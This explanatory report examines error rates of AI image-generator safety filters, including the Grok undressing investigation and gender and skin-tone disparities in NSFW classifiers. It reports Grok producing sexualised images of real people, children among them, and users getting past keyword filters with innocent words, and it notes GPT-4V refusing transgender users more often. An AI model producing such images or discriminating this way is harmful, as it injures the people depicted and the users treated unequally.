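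A single error rate for FLUX.2 might not mean much anyway, because different operators run it with different filters. Anyone can download the version described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, whose licence requires either filters or manual review. The company supplies filters with the model, and its own hosted service also uses filters from Microsoft and Hive, a moderation company. Developers can adjust the filters for gore and some other content. An error rate would therefore need a description of the filter and its settings.

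xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, is harder to assess from its own publications. The best evidence comes from an official investigation, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Even there, xAI provided no metrics to show that its new safeguards worked in the standalone Grok app and website.

| Company and product | Misses | False blocks | Breakdown by people depicted |
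|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sora 2 | Yes, by category | Yes, by category | No |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Only as a share of hostile prompts | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | No | No | No |
| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 | No | No | No |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 | No | No | No |
| xAI, standalone Grok | No metrics given to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | No metrics given | No metrics given |

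The Sora 2 card is the most useful of these documents because it reports both types of error together. The last column is empty for every product, but a company can measure differences between groups, since OpenAI's later card for its child-abuse classifier reports recall by racial group.

### What the Grok investigation found about filtering

In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit pictures on the site, including other people's, with Grok. Within days, users were using Grok to undress real people in photographs. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cited an outside estimate that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children, but took no position on the exact number.

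xAI told the investigators that it had filtered both inputs and outputs. Its example was a classifier that checked for key words such as "child". The companies also explained how users had got around the safeguards, with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". A word list is no use against that, but an output filter that examined the finished picture could still have caught it. The Commissioner concluded that the safeguards were insufficient, but did not test them layer by layer, so the findings don't show whether xAI's output filter failed to recognise the pictures or applied too lax a rule.

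Some of these pictures would be hard to judge for any filter that checks only the output. An image of a woman in a bikini may be harmless if the generator invented her, but a serious violation if she is a real person who was fully dressed in the original photograph. Neither xAI nor X Corp., the company that runs X, had a process for checking that the people shown had consented. By the time of the final report, xAI was testing a system that would take the context of the prompt into account.

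The companies' evidence that their fixes had worked was weak. X Corp. reported in March 2026 that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The Commissioner objected that the company had not said how many violations there were to begin with. Without that total, the fall could have been from 200 to 100 or from 2 million to 1 million, and readers cannot tell from either figure how many violations the filter missed.

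User reports could not provide a full count of harmful images. By March 6, X Corp. had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. But images made in the standalone app stay private unless the user shares a link, so usually only the person who requested an image can report it. xAI admitted that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in the app.

The Commissioner recommended an independent audit every year, with statistics on how well the safeguards work. Both companies agreed, but they refused to suspend Grok's image generator in the meantime. The audit will go to the Commissioner, so its figures may never become public. Regulators elsewhere may provide more evidence. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, published an update on its Grok investigation in October. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, described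 the European Commission's investigation in December as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

### Independent tests of ordinary use

The company tests rely mostly on hostile prompts. Some of the outside evidence on ordinary requests comes from individual users. That user evidence is useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often they occur.

One reviewer gave a standard set of prompts to many image generators. The *MAI-Image 2.5 contact sheet* from Nate's Image Model Arena reports that Microsoft's generator refused prompts for a 1950s sock hop, a 1980s roller disco and two advertisements showing people eating burgers, as well as a whole section of fashion and portrait prompts. The error messages cited a content safety violation on Microsoft's cloud service but did not specify whether the prompt or the finished picture had triggered it. The site's *Grok Imagine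 contact sheet* records no refusals across 40 prompts. Given what had happened on X, that is hardly proof of a good filter, since a generator with no filter would get the same result.

Google's developer forum has similar complaints about Nano Banana Pro, the popular name for Gemini 3 Pro Image. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user reports that the safety filter had begun to block sleepwear, and another describes similar trouble with a virtual try-on tool. In another thread, *Nano Banana Pro*, a user in the lingerie trade complains about blocked pictures of swimwear and everyday clothing. The threads show that the problem affected people with an ordinary commercial use for the pictures, but not how common it was, because people whose pictures went through had no reason to post.

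Two organisations examined Grok more systematically. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered the mobile app, the website and the Grok account on X, and rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", partly because of failing content moderation. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) analysed a sample of 20,000 images that the Grok account generated at the request of real users around the turn of the year. About half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. By mid-January, that share had fallen below 10%, but Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures, including full nudity.

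A sample of real output reflects everyday use better than the company tests do, but it contains only pictures that Grok delivered. If 1,000 delivered pictures include 100 unsafe ones, the filter may have blocked another 900 unsafe ones or none, so its FNR could be 10% or 100%. Pictures in the minimal clothing category also don't necessarily violate policy, since they would include an invented swimmer on a beach. To calculate an FNR, AI Forensics would need the pictures that Grok's filter blocked and xAI's written policy to judge them by.

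## Are images of women misjudged more often than images of men?

Several classifiers flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. In one audit, the gap ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 28, depending on the classifier. In a later audit, some models flagged harmless pictures of men more often. These error rates come from photographs and works of art, not generated images.

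### Three classifiers on everyday photographs

In their audit of three unmodified classifiers on harmless photographs, Leu and colleagues split the results by the gender that annotators had perceived:

| Harmless pictures flagged | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class network | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.80% |
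| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

The audit's headline gap of 17.9 percentage points is for LAION's detector on the GCC photographs. The GCC rates by gender don't quite match the paper's totals. They imply about 795 flags for this detector, but the paper reports 834. Even if all the missing flags were on pictures of men, the rate for women would still be about 15 times as high as the rate for men.

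Stable Diffusion's checker is the only one of the three built into an image generator, and its gaps are far smaller. On MSCOCO, women appeared in 31% of the pictures and 31% of those the checker flagged, compared with 74% of those LAION's detector flagged. The checker's gap of 1.4 points on GCC is small, but larger than chance would usually produce with this many pictures.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 harmless pictures, 500 of women and 500 of men. If the GCC rates held for generated pictures, which the audit didn't test, LAION's detector would pass about 407 pictures of women and 497 of men. Women would then make up 45% of the pictures users saw, compared with 49.6% under Stable Diffusion's checker.

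### Are the photographs comparable?

The women and men in these collections were often doing different things. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) describes the GCC annotations that the audit used. Annotators marked 42.8% of the women as posing, compared with 21% of the men, and 5.1% of the women as doing sport, compared with 26.9% of the men. A classifier that reacted to posing, regardless of gender, would flag a larger share of the women than of the men.

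A difference in posing can't explain the largest gaps. Even if a classifier flagged only posed pictures, and did so equally often for both genders, the rate for women would be about twice the rate for men (42.8 divided by 21). On GCC, the rate for women was 28 times the rate for men with LAION's detector and six times with the five-class network. With Stable Diffusion's checker it was only 1.35 times the rate for men, so posing could account for that whole gap.

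Clothing is a more serious problem because the annotations don't record it. If more of the posing women than the posing men wore swimwear, some of the gap would reflect clothing instead of gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) similarly argues that spurious features distort the results of gender tests built on real photographs, including those in MSCOCO. Spurious features are things that happen to accompany one gender in a collection.

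GCC's compilers had already filtered its pictures for pornography, as Garcia and colleagues note, and this could also hide part of the gap. If the filter wrongly removed more pictures of women than of men, the audit lacked the pictures that classifiers are most likely to misjudge.

The gender labels were fairly consistent. Three annotators looked at a cropped image of each person, so that the setting wouldn't influence them, and all three agreed on gender 92.5% of the time. But they could choose only "man", "woman" or "unsure", and they were judging appearance, not identity.

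### What do the heat maps show?

Leu and colleagues made their heat maps with two methods. For the five-class network they used Grad-CAM, which works from inside the classifier. As the network processes a picture, it produces many coarse grids of numbers called feature maps, in which each cell still corresponds to one area of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the "porn" score would respond to a small change in each feature map, and uses the result as that map's weight. The heat in each cell is then:

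heat(cell) = max(0, w₁A₁(cell) + w₂A₂(cell) + …)

Here A₁ is the first feature map and w₁ is its weight. Heat maps are usually made from the last feature maps. In this type of network, those have only 8 by 8 cells, so the heat map shows roughly where the important area was but not its fine details.

For the two classifiers built on CLIP, the researchers used RISE, which hides random parts of a picture in different copies and needs only the classifier's output. It gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. Suppose the score averages 0.8 when a woman's face is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden, but 0.55 whether or not a window behind her is visible. RISE then gives the face 0.8 and the window 0.55, so the face appears hotter.

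For LAION's detector, the heat maps highlighted the face in almost every wrongly flagged picture. In one, the heat map centred on a woman's face even though the man beside her had much more skin exposed. The heat maps for the other two classifiers also highlighted women's faces among other areas, though less prominently for Stable Diffusion's checker.

Few men were flagged, and Leu and colleagues noticed that many of these men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. They concluded that traits people associate with women can be enough to trigger a flag, and that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's bare torsos.

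The heat maps are weaker evidence for that conclusion than the error rates are for a gap. A heat map shows which area of a picture raised the score, but not which property of that area raised it. If a woman's face is highlighted, the classifier may have responded to femininity, make-up, an open mouth or the fact that the picture is a close-up. Faces might also be highlighted in pictures of men or in pictures that the classifier passed, and the paper's examples are all false flags. The picture of the woman and the man is stronger evidence because it compares two people under identical conditions, but it is only one picture.

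The observation about gender-nonconforming men has a similar weakness. The published rates imply that LAION's detector flagged only about 64 pictures of men from MSCOCO, and the five-class network about 19. The audit doesn't include a count of the gender-nonconforming men the classifiers passed, so it can't show how much higher their risk of being flagged was. A better test would change only one feature of a picture and run the classifier again.

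### Commercial raciness scores

Two journalists investigated commercial image classifiers for The Guardian in 2023. One of them, Gianluca Mauro, posed in long trousers with a bare chest, and Microsoft's classifier gave the picture a raciness score below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when he held the bra beside him instead.

The person and the amount of bare chest barely changed, so the bra, a garment associated with women, almost certainly caused the jump, even though a man was wearing it. But this test involved one person and one classifier, and it doesn't show how Microsoft's classifier would score a bare-chested woman.

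The journalists also compared a photograph of two women in underwear with one of two men in underwear. Microsoft's classifier scored the women at 96% and the men at 14%. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the women's picture got 8 views in an hour and the men's got 655. The gap could mean that LinkedIn used a score like this to limit the women's post, but the company didn't confirm it, and posts can differ in reach for other reasons.

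Microsoft disputed the broader claim. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, told the newspaper that initial results did not suggest disproportionately more false positives for women. The journalists reported examples but no error rate for each gender. Their examples show that classifiers can rate similar pictures very differently, but not how often this happens.

### When everyone is nude

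Works of art allow a different comparison, because a collection of nudes removes most of the uncertainty about clothing. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, the study by Riccio and colleagues that treated every artistic nude as harmless, also gives results by gender for the WikiArt collection:

| WikiArt nudes flagged | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% |
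| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% |

The differences for NudeNet and Private Detector were statistically significant. OpenNSFW2, which blocked by far the most art, treated female and male nudes almost alike.

OpenNSFW2's gap between male and female nudes also changed direction from one period to another. Among works from 1800 to 1850, it flagged 55.7% of male nudes and 45.5% of female ones, but judging by the percentages, this group contained only about 61 male nudes, so chance could explain the difference. Among works from 2000 onwards, all three classifiers flagged female nudes more often. NudeNet, for example, flagged 7.9% of female nudes and 1.0% of male ones.

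All three classifiers flagged 81 of the works, 75 of which showed at least one female body. But the collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones, so most of the flagged works would show women even if the classifiers treated male and female nudes alike.

The gaps here are much smaller than those LAION's detector showed on photographs. This may be because the photographs mostly showed clothed people, so a classifier that treated a woman's face as evidence of nudity had more chances to misjudge them. But Riccio and colleagues tested different classifiers from Leu and colleagues, so the comparison can't confirm this.

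### Do newer models behave differently?

Vision-language models, which can judge a picture against a written policy, can differ in whether they are stricter with pictures of men or women. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared them with older similarity-based classifiers on the annotated GCC photographs. Two of the models in the comparison were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. The models that wrote out reasons made their decisions easier to inspect, but they did not consistently reduce the bias.

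Replacing an older filter with a vision-language model may not remove the gap in errors between images of women and images of men, and may even reverse it. A correction designed for a filter that flags too many images of women could widen the gap in one that flags too many images of men.

The photograph audits sort people into women and men, leaving out anyone the annotators couldn't place, and they don't identify transgender people. Research on transgender people mostly addresses other parts of the problem. For *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a scenario in which a classifier removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They worried that such classifiers would flag queer bodies regardless of context, and that drag performers and transgender creators would lose income and contact with their communities. Their concerns are informed, but they come from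 discussing a scenario rather than measuring a classifier.

*Refusal as silence* (2026) gave GPT-4V the same picture and the same task, classifying a person's gender, but varied the user's identity in the prompt. The model refused more often when the user was transgender or non-binary. However, a filter could treat users unequally and still judge all the people in their pictures alike.

*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) examined three image generators instead and found that they showed some non-cisgender identities as more sexualised. Even an accurate filter could therefore block images of these identities more often. None of these three studies gives a filter's error rate on pictures of transgender people.

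### Training data

If women appear mostly in sexual pictures in the training data, a classifier can learn to treat female features as evidence that a picture is sexual. Web collections are probably skewed this way. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searching LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for "Desi", "Nun" or "Latina" repeatedly brought up NSFW images. *Large image datasets* (2020) scored the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard training set, for NSFW content and found that young women dominated the highest-scoring categories.

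Part of this evidence is circular, because the ImageNet scores came from an NSFW classifier. If that classifier scored pictures of women too high, it would exaggerate the skew that is supposed to explain such errors. *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, has the same problem. It reports that searches for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" gave racier results than searches for "American women", but it measured raciness with Google's own image analysis software. Doh and colleagues also faced this problem when they compared how often the five-class network flagged generated pictures of women and men, and they warned that the detector itself might be biased.

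LAION's detector and Stable Diffusion's checker use the same type of CLIP encoder, which neither developer retrained. Yet in the audit, the detector flagged images of women in GCC 28 times as often as images of men, while the checker flagged them 1.35 times as often. Associations inside CLIP can't explain this gap alone. The main difference between the two filters is that the developers added a small network trained on labelled web pictures to the detector, and a fixed list of concepts to the checker.

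That suggests the gap comes from the detector's training set, but it doesn't show whether the pictures or their labels cause it. To find out, someone would have to retrain the small network on a set with equal shares of women and men in both the safe and unsafe classes, then measure how much of the gap remained.

### Labellers

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suggested to The Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training photographs and might associate a man working out with fitness but consider a woman working out racy. Another possible explanation is that the labellers came from a more conservative culture. No one has tested either idea on the commercial classifiers, whose makers don't say who labelled the photographs.

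Hired labellers can't fully explain the gap between women and men in the open classifiers. The five-class network got its labels from the Reddit forums where the pictures had appeared, and it still flagged images of women about six times as often as images of men on GCC. If human judgment caused that gap, it was largely that of the people who chose where to post the pictures.

A classifier can also learn from another classifier's labels. NudeNet's developers first trained it on 160,000 pictures that Yahoo's classifier had labelled. But on the WikiArt nudes, NudeNet showed a gender gap and OpenNSFW2, a version of Yahoo's classifier, did not. NudeNet's gap on art therefore seems to have a source other than Yahoo's labels, perhaps the additional pictures its developers used.

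OpenAI similarly used raciness scores from Microsoft's image service to clean the labels for DALL·E 3's output classifier, after checking 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a cut-off. On one test set, the cleaning cut the false positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6% with almost no loss of recall. If Microsoft's scores were higher for images of women, as The Guardian's examples suggest they sometimes were, the classifier could have learned the same bias. OpenAI published no breakdown by gender, so we can't tell whether the classifier improved equally for images of women and men.

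People don't always rate pictures of women as less safe, either. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, the generated pictures with significantly higher NSFW ratings included men from both positively and negatively worded prompts, but women only from negatively worded ones. The pictures differed, so the result doesn't isolate bias in the raters, but it counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which people just see women as more sexual. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) takes a more useful approach by comparing classifiers' scores with ratings from people grouped by gender, age and ethnicity.

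### Policies

Many policies define nudity more broadly for women. *Visual Moderation*, Hive's guide to a commercial classifier, groups female nipples visible through sheer clothing with genitals, but puts shirtless men in the milder "suggestive" class. The nudity policy tested in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* forbids visible female nipples but not male ones.

That policy also shows a problem with dividing a nudity rule into male and female categories. Its headings are "Male and Transgender Nudity" and "Female and Transgender Nudity", so transgender people fall under both. To apply the policy to an image of a bare-chested transgender man, a classifier would have to treat his nipples as either male or female, and the policy doesn't specify which.

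A rule that forbids toplessness only in women can explain why a classifier blocks more topless women than topless men, and those blocks aren't errors under that rule. But it can't directly explain why a classifier flags a clothed woman who is eating or playing sport, which no ordinary nudity policy forbids. The rule could contribute indirectly, through the training labels. If labellers marked topless women as unsafe and topless men as safe, a classifier trained on those labels would learn that pictures of women are more often unsafe, and might then flag clothed women too.

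The combination of training pictures and labels is the most plausible cause of the large gap on photographs, while policy matters most for images showing bare chests. No experiment described here has changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

### Attempts to correct the gap

OpenAI found the clearest evidence of a filter disproportionately removing images of women when it prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, the image generator it released in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filters for sexual and violent images cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. A test generator trained on the filtered images drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". One trained on the unfiltered images also drew more men than women, but the imbalance was smaller.

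The company had set these filters to catch nearly everything, and they removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly pictures that broke no rule. Instead of changing the filters, it changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. A separate classifier estimated whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and OpenAI calculated:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

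If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight was 0.8/0.2, or 4. The picture then counted as four pictures in the generator's training, which made up for similar ones that the filters had removed. After this correction, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in captions were each within about 1% of their original values. This was a large improvement, although OpenAI acknowledged that counting words in captions only roughly measures who appears in the pictures.

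Extra weight on one training picture can make up for the loss of another, but this correction can't work for an output filter, because a user whose picture is blocked gains nothing when someone else's gets through.

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) proposes a correction that can be applied to finished pictures. If a prompt produces ten pictures and eight show only masculine-looking people, the system could reject three of the eight at random and generate replacements until the genders balance. Users would see more women, but the system would discard harmless pictures of men, and any false blocking of pictures of women would continue.

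Better classifiers might help more directly, but a lower overall error rate doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between images of women and images of men. Riccio and colleagues reduced false blocks of art with their CLIP-based method, but they report its results only for each collection as a whole, so readers can't tell whether it still wrongly blocked female nudes more often than male ones.

### Misses

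The photograph audits measured only false blocks. A classifier that gives women higher scores regardless of content would probably miss unsafe pictures of women less often than unsafe pictures of men, but this is only a prediction from the false blocks.

It is hard to use generated pictures to test whether classifiers misjudge images of women more often, because generators don't draw nude women and nude men in the same way. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) examined pictures from several Stable Diffusion models. In 54% of the pictures of nude men, the frame ended at the waist, leaving out the genitals, while only 18% of the pictures of nude women covered or left out the genitals. Some of the men also had female anatomy.

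A filter that flagged every one of these pictures with visible genitals and no others would miss 54% of the male nudes and 18% of the female ones, even though it applied the same test to both. Whether those count as misses depends on the policy, since few policies prohibit showing a man bare-chested from the waist up. A fair comparison would need pictures matched for what is visible, with labels that follow one stated policy.

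Riccio and colleagues tried a CLIP-based method on pornography from Reddit. Most of the images it missed showed female models in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse. This doesn't establish a higher miss rate for images of women, because most of the misses would show women if most of the collection did.

Filters can also miss violence against women when it appears in a sexual picture. *What counts as harm?* (2026) tested commercial classifiers on 100 thumbnails from mainstream pornography. The classifiers flagged guns as violent but missed acts such as strangulation. The paper argues that systems treat violence and pornography as mutually exclusive because of training data, moderation standards and developers' biases. An operator that blocked all pornography would still stop these pictures, but one that allowed adult content and banned violence might let them through. Its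 overall miss rate for violence would not reveal the problem.

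## Do skin tone and exposed skin change the errors?

Older filters that count skin-coloured pixels recognise very dark skin less reliably, so they are more likely to miss nudity when the person has dark skin. Modern classifiers don't count pixels, but the three that Leu and colleagues audited all blocked harmless photographs of lighter-skinned people more often than those of darker-skinned people. They may also miss more unsafe images of darker-skinned people, but a non-exhaustive search of the research literature found no study that measured an output filter's misses by skin tone.

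### Counting skin pixels

According to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, early filters judged a picture by the share of its pixels that looked like skin. A close-up portrait defeats this method because it is mostly skin but not nude. Emon (2020), in *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development*, tried to solve the problem by treating the face separately:

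1. A Google face detector looks for a face and marks the area it covers.
2. A colour rule classifies every pixel as skin or not skin.
3. The program counts the skin pixels in the whole picture and in the face area.
4. If there is a face, the program calls the picture nude when the face contains less than 15% of all the skin pixels.
5. If there is no face, the program calls the picture nude when skin makes up more than 38% of all its pixels.

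The colour rule uses a pixel's red, green and blue values (R, G and B), which run from 0 to 255. It also uses hue (H), an angle on the colour wheel, and saturation (S), which is 0 for grey and 1 for the purest colour. A pixel counts as skin only if it meets all of these conditions:

- R > 95, G > 40 and B > 20
- R > G, R > B and |R − G| > 15
- 0 ≤ H ≤ 50
- 0.23 ≤ S ≤ 0.78

When red is the largest value, as the rule requires, hue and saturation are:

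H = 60 × (G − B) / (R − min(G, B))

S = (R − min(G, B)) / R

Take a pixel of dark brown skin with the values (90, 60, 45). Its hue is 60 × 15/45, or 20, and its saturation is 45/90, or 0.50. Both are well within the limits, and so are its green and blue values. But its red value is 90, just below the limit, so the rule classifies it as not skin. Here is that pixel with five other invented ones:

| Pixel | R, G, B | H | S | Result |
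|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 90, 60, 45 | 20 | 0.50 | Not skin (R too low) |
| The same skin in brighter light | 126, 84, 63 | 20 | 0.50 | Skin |
| Light skin | 220, 170, 140 | 22.5 | 0.36 | Skin |
| The same light skin in shade | 88, 68, 56 | 22.5 | 0.36 | Not skin (R too low) |
| Very pale skin in glare | 250, 225, 210 | 22.5 | 0.16 | Not skin (S too low) |
| Dry sand | 210, 180, 140 | 34 | 0.33 | Skin |

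Brighter or dimmer light scales the red, green and blue values together, which leaves hue and saturation unchanged but can move red across its fixed minimum. Light skin falls below that minimum only in deep shade, but dark skin can fall below it in ordinary light. No pixel in a black-and-white picture counts as skin, as Emon acknowledges, because its red, green and blue values are equal and the rule requires R > G.

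### From wrong pixels to wrong decisions

Suppose a nude torso fills 60% of a picture and no face is visible. If the rule recognises 90% of the skin, it counts 54% of the picture as skin, which is above the 38% limit, and the program labels the picture nude. If the rule recognises only half of the skin, as might happen with darker skin, it counts 30% and the program misses the nudity.

A visible face makes the method more robust to missed skin. If the face makes up 8% of a person's visible skin and the rule misses half of the skin everywhere, the face is still 8% of the skin detected, so the program still classifies the picture as nude. This fails if the face is well lit and the body is in shadow. The method also depends on finding the face. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial services on artificially degraded pictures and reports an error measure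 of 9.7% for darker-skinned people and 8.5% for lighter-skinned people. Dim lighting raised the errors for both groups.

Skin-coloured objects cause false blocks. If a fully clothed person stands on a beach, the face might cover 4% of the picture and the sand 40%. The program counts the sand as skin, so the face makes up only about 9% of the total "skin", which is low enough for the program to label the picture nude.

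Emon reports that the rule detected 94.89% of skin pixels and wrongly accepted 7.24% of other pixels. These pixel errors can make the rule misjudge a whole picture. If a clothed person's face covers 1% of a picture and no other skin is visible, the rule would correctly mark about 0.95% of the picture as skin and wrongly mark 7.17%. The face would then make up 12% of the pixels marked as skin, which is under the 15% limit, so the wrongly marked pixels alone would cause a false block.

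The 94.89% is also an average over about 5.6 million skin pixels, with no breakdown by skin tone. If 90% of the pixels came from lighter skin and the rule detected 99% of those, it could detect only 58% of the pixels from darker skin and still average 94.9%. Emon tested the whole program on 435 nude and 345 other pictures. He gives its accuracy as 97% in one place and 95% in others, and doesn't separate misses from false blocks.

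### Skin detection by skin tone

Xu, Sarkar and Abbott (2022), in *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation*, broke down their results by skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists developed this scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and it has six types, from I (the lightest) to VI (the darkest). The researchers compared each method's output with skin areas that people had marked by hand in 2,000 test pictures.

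They also ran the methods on about 40,000 photographs of faces, grouped as Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African. Nobody had marked the skin in these photographs by hand, so the researchers measured what share of the rectangle around each face the method classified as skin. The correct share should be similar for every group, but below 100% because the rectangle includes eyes and hair.

| Method | F1, types I to V | F1, type VI | Face area called skin, Caucasian | Face area called skin, African |
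|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolkur colour rule | 0.68–0.70 | 0.47 | 62% | 37% |
| Dahmani colour rule | 0.66–0.72 | 0.56 | 60% | 50% |
| Jones colour statistics | 0.65–0.76 | 0.47 | 47% | 20% |
| U-Net, a neural network | 0.87–0.92 | 0.85 | 65% | 68% |
| U-Net trained on altered colours | 0.89–0.91 | 0.86 | 77% | 79% |

The Kolkur rule did about equally well on skin types I to V and much worse on type VI, as one would expect from a fixed limit that only the darkest skin often fails to reach. Emon based the 2020 rule on the Kolkur rule and one other, so Emon's rule probably has a similar weakness, although Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

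The neural network narrowed the gap because it can also use texture and surroundings, but it still relied heavily on colour. On black-and-white versions of the test pictures, the area it marked barely overlapped the real skin. Xu and colleagues then trained it on copies of the pictures with altered hue, saturation and brightness, and the overlap rose to 69% of the combined area. The altered colours helped only slightly with type VI skin, and a second network's type VI score fell a little.

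These networks only detect skin. A filter built on one would still need a threshold for how much skin to allow, and a swimmer can show more skin than someone in an explicit picture.

### What the audit of modern classifiers found

None of the three classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited uses a skin-colour rule. From their heat maps, the researchers judged that exposed skin mattered to the five-class network and, to a smaller extent, to LAION's detector. They also split the harmless photographs into those of people whom annotators perceived as having lighter or darker skin. The counts and intervals here are calculated from the published rates and group sizes:

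| Harmless pictures flagged | Lighter skin | Darker skin | 95% confidence interval for darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, five-class network | 63 of 8,607 (0.73%) | 1 of 1,048 (0.10%) | 0.002%–0.53% |
| GCC, LAION's detector | 719 of 8,607 (8.4%) | 20 of 1,048 (1.9%) | 1.2%–2.9% |
| GCC, Stable Diffusion's checker | 447 of 8,607 (5.2%) | 17 of 1,048 (1.6%) | 0.9%–2.6% |
| MSCOCO, five-class network | 52 of 10,635 (0.49%) | 3 of 1,358 (0.22%) | 0.05%–0.65% |
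| MSCOCO, LAION's detector | 250 of 10,635 (2.4%) | 16 of 1,358 (1.2%) | 0.7%–1.9% |
| MSCOCO, Stable Diffusion's checker | 169 of 10,635 (1.6%) | 10 of 1,358 (0.7%) | 0.4%–1.4% |

The five-class network's rate for darker skin on GCC rests on a single picture. One more flag would have doubled it. The upper end of its interval is the true rate p at which one flag or none would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

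(1 − p)^1048 + 1048 × p × (1 − p)^1047 = 0.025

This gives p = 0.53%. The interval for lighter skin runs from about 0.56% to 0.94%, so the two intervals don't quite overlap, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The measured rate for lighter skin is 7.7 times the rate for darker skin, but the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from 1.3 to about 300.

LAION's detector provides better evidence because it flagged more pictures. On GCC, its interval for lighter skin is about 7.8% to 9.0%, far above the interval for darker skin. The five-class network on MSCOCO provides the weakest evidence of the six comparisons. If skin tone made no difference there, three or fewer of its 55 flags would still be for pictures of darker-skinned people about 12% of the time.

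Leu and colleagues urge caution because the lighter-skinned groups were about eight times as large as the darker-skinned ones. The imbalance leaves the rates for the darker-skinned groups imprecise, though it doesn't by itself push them in either direction. The labels also put everyone into only two skin-tone categories, so the audit couldn't detect whether a classifier treated very dark skin differently from medium brown skin.

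### Gender and clothing as explanations

A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for other differences between the two groups of photographs. The audit doesn't break down its results by gender and skin tone together. LAION's detector flagged women far more often than men, so if the darker-skinned group had a smaller share of women, its rate would be lower even if skin tone had no effect.

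Given the detector's GCC rates for women (18.5%) and men (0.66%), that shortage could produce the two skin-tone rates by itself only if women appeared in about 43% of the lighter-skinned pictures and 7% of the darker-skinned ones. A gap that wide seems unlikely, though a smaller one could account for part of the result.

Gender can't explain why Stable Diffusion's checker flagged only 1.6% of images of people with darker skin. On GCC, it flagged 5.5% of images of women and 4.1% of images of men, so any mix of the two would give a rate of at least 4.1%.

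Clothing could explain much more. Suppose a classifier ignores skin tone and flags half of all harmless swimwear pictures and 1% of other harmless pictures. If 15% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people and 2% of those of darker-skinned people showed swimwear, it would flag 8.4% and 2.0% of them, respectively, which almost exactly matches the rates for LAION's detector. The annotations don't record clothing, so nobody can check this from the audit's tables.

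A measure that Abdel Magid and colleagues used on generated images could help. A program labels each part of a person as body skin, face, clothing or hair, and then calculates:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

If body skin covers 30,000 pixels, the face 10,000, clothing 50,000 and hair 10,000, the exposure is 30,000 out of 100,000, or 0.30. Unlike the old skin share, this measure leaves out the background and doesn't count a face as exposed skin. Researchers could compare lighter- and darker-skinned people with the same exposure and gender. They would first have to check that the program finds dark skin as reliably as light skin, or they would repeat the error of the colour rules.

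### Fewer false blocks could mean more misses

The filter wrongly blocks fewer pictures of darker-skinned people, but even if skin tone causes this gap, they aren't necessarily better off. The classifier might give lower scores to all pictures of them, whether harmless or unsafe. With a single threshold, it would then wrongly block fewer harmless pictures but miss more unsafe ones.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the scores of harmless pictures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of unsafe pictures follow the same curve shifted 3 units higher. A threshold that blocks 8.4% of harmless pictures of lighter-skinned people misses 5% of the unsafe ones. If every score for darker-skinned people is 0.69 units lower, their FPR falls to 1.9%, the rate found in the audit, and their FNR rises to 18%.

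If the harmless pictures alone scored lower, the FPR would also be 1.9%, but the FNR would stay at 5%, so the classifier would be more accurate on pictures of darker-skinned people. The audit's results fit both cases equally well because it used no unsafe pictures.

The difference matters most to people depicted without their consent. In the version with lower scores throughout, a fake nude of a darker-skinned woman would be more than three times as likely to get past the filter as one of a lighter-skinned woman. OpenAI reported a racial gap in misses for its child-abuse classifier, which shows that such a difference is possible but doesn't show that output filters have one.

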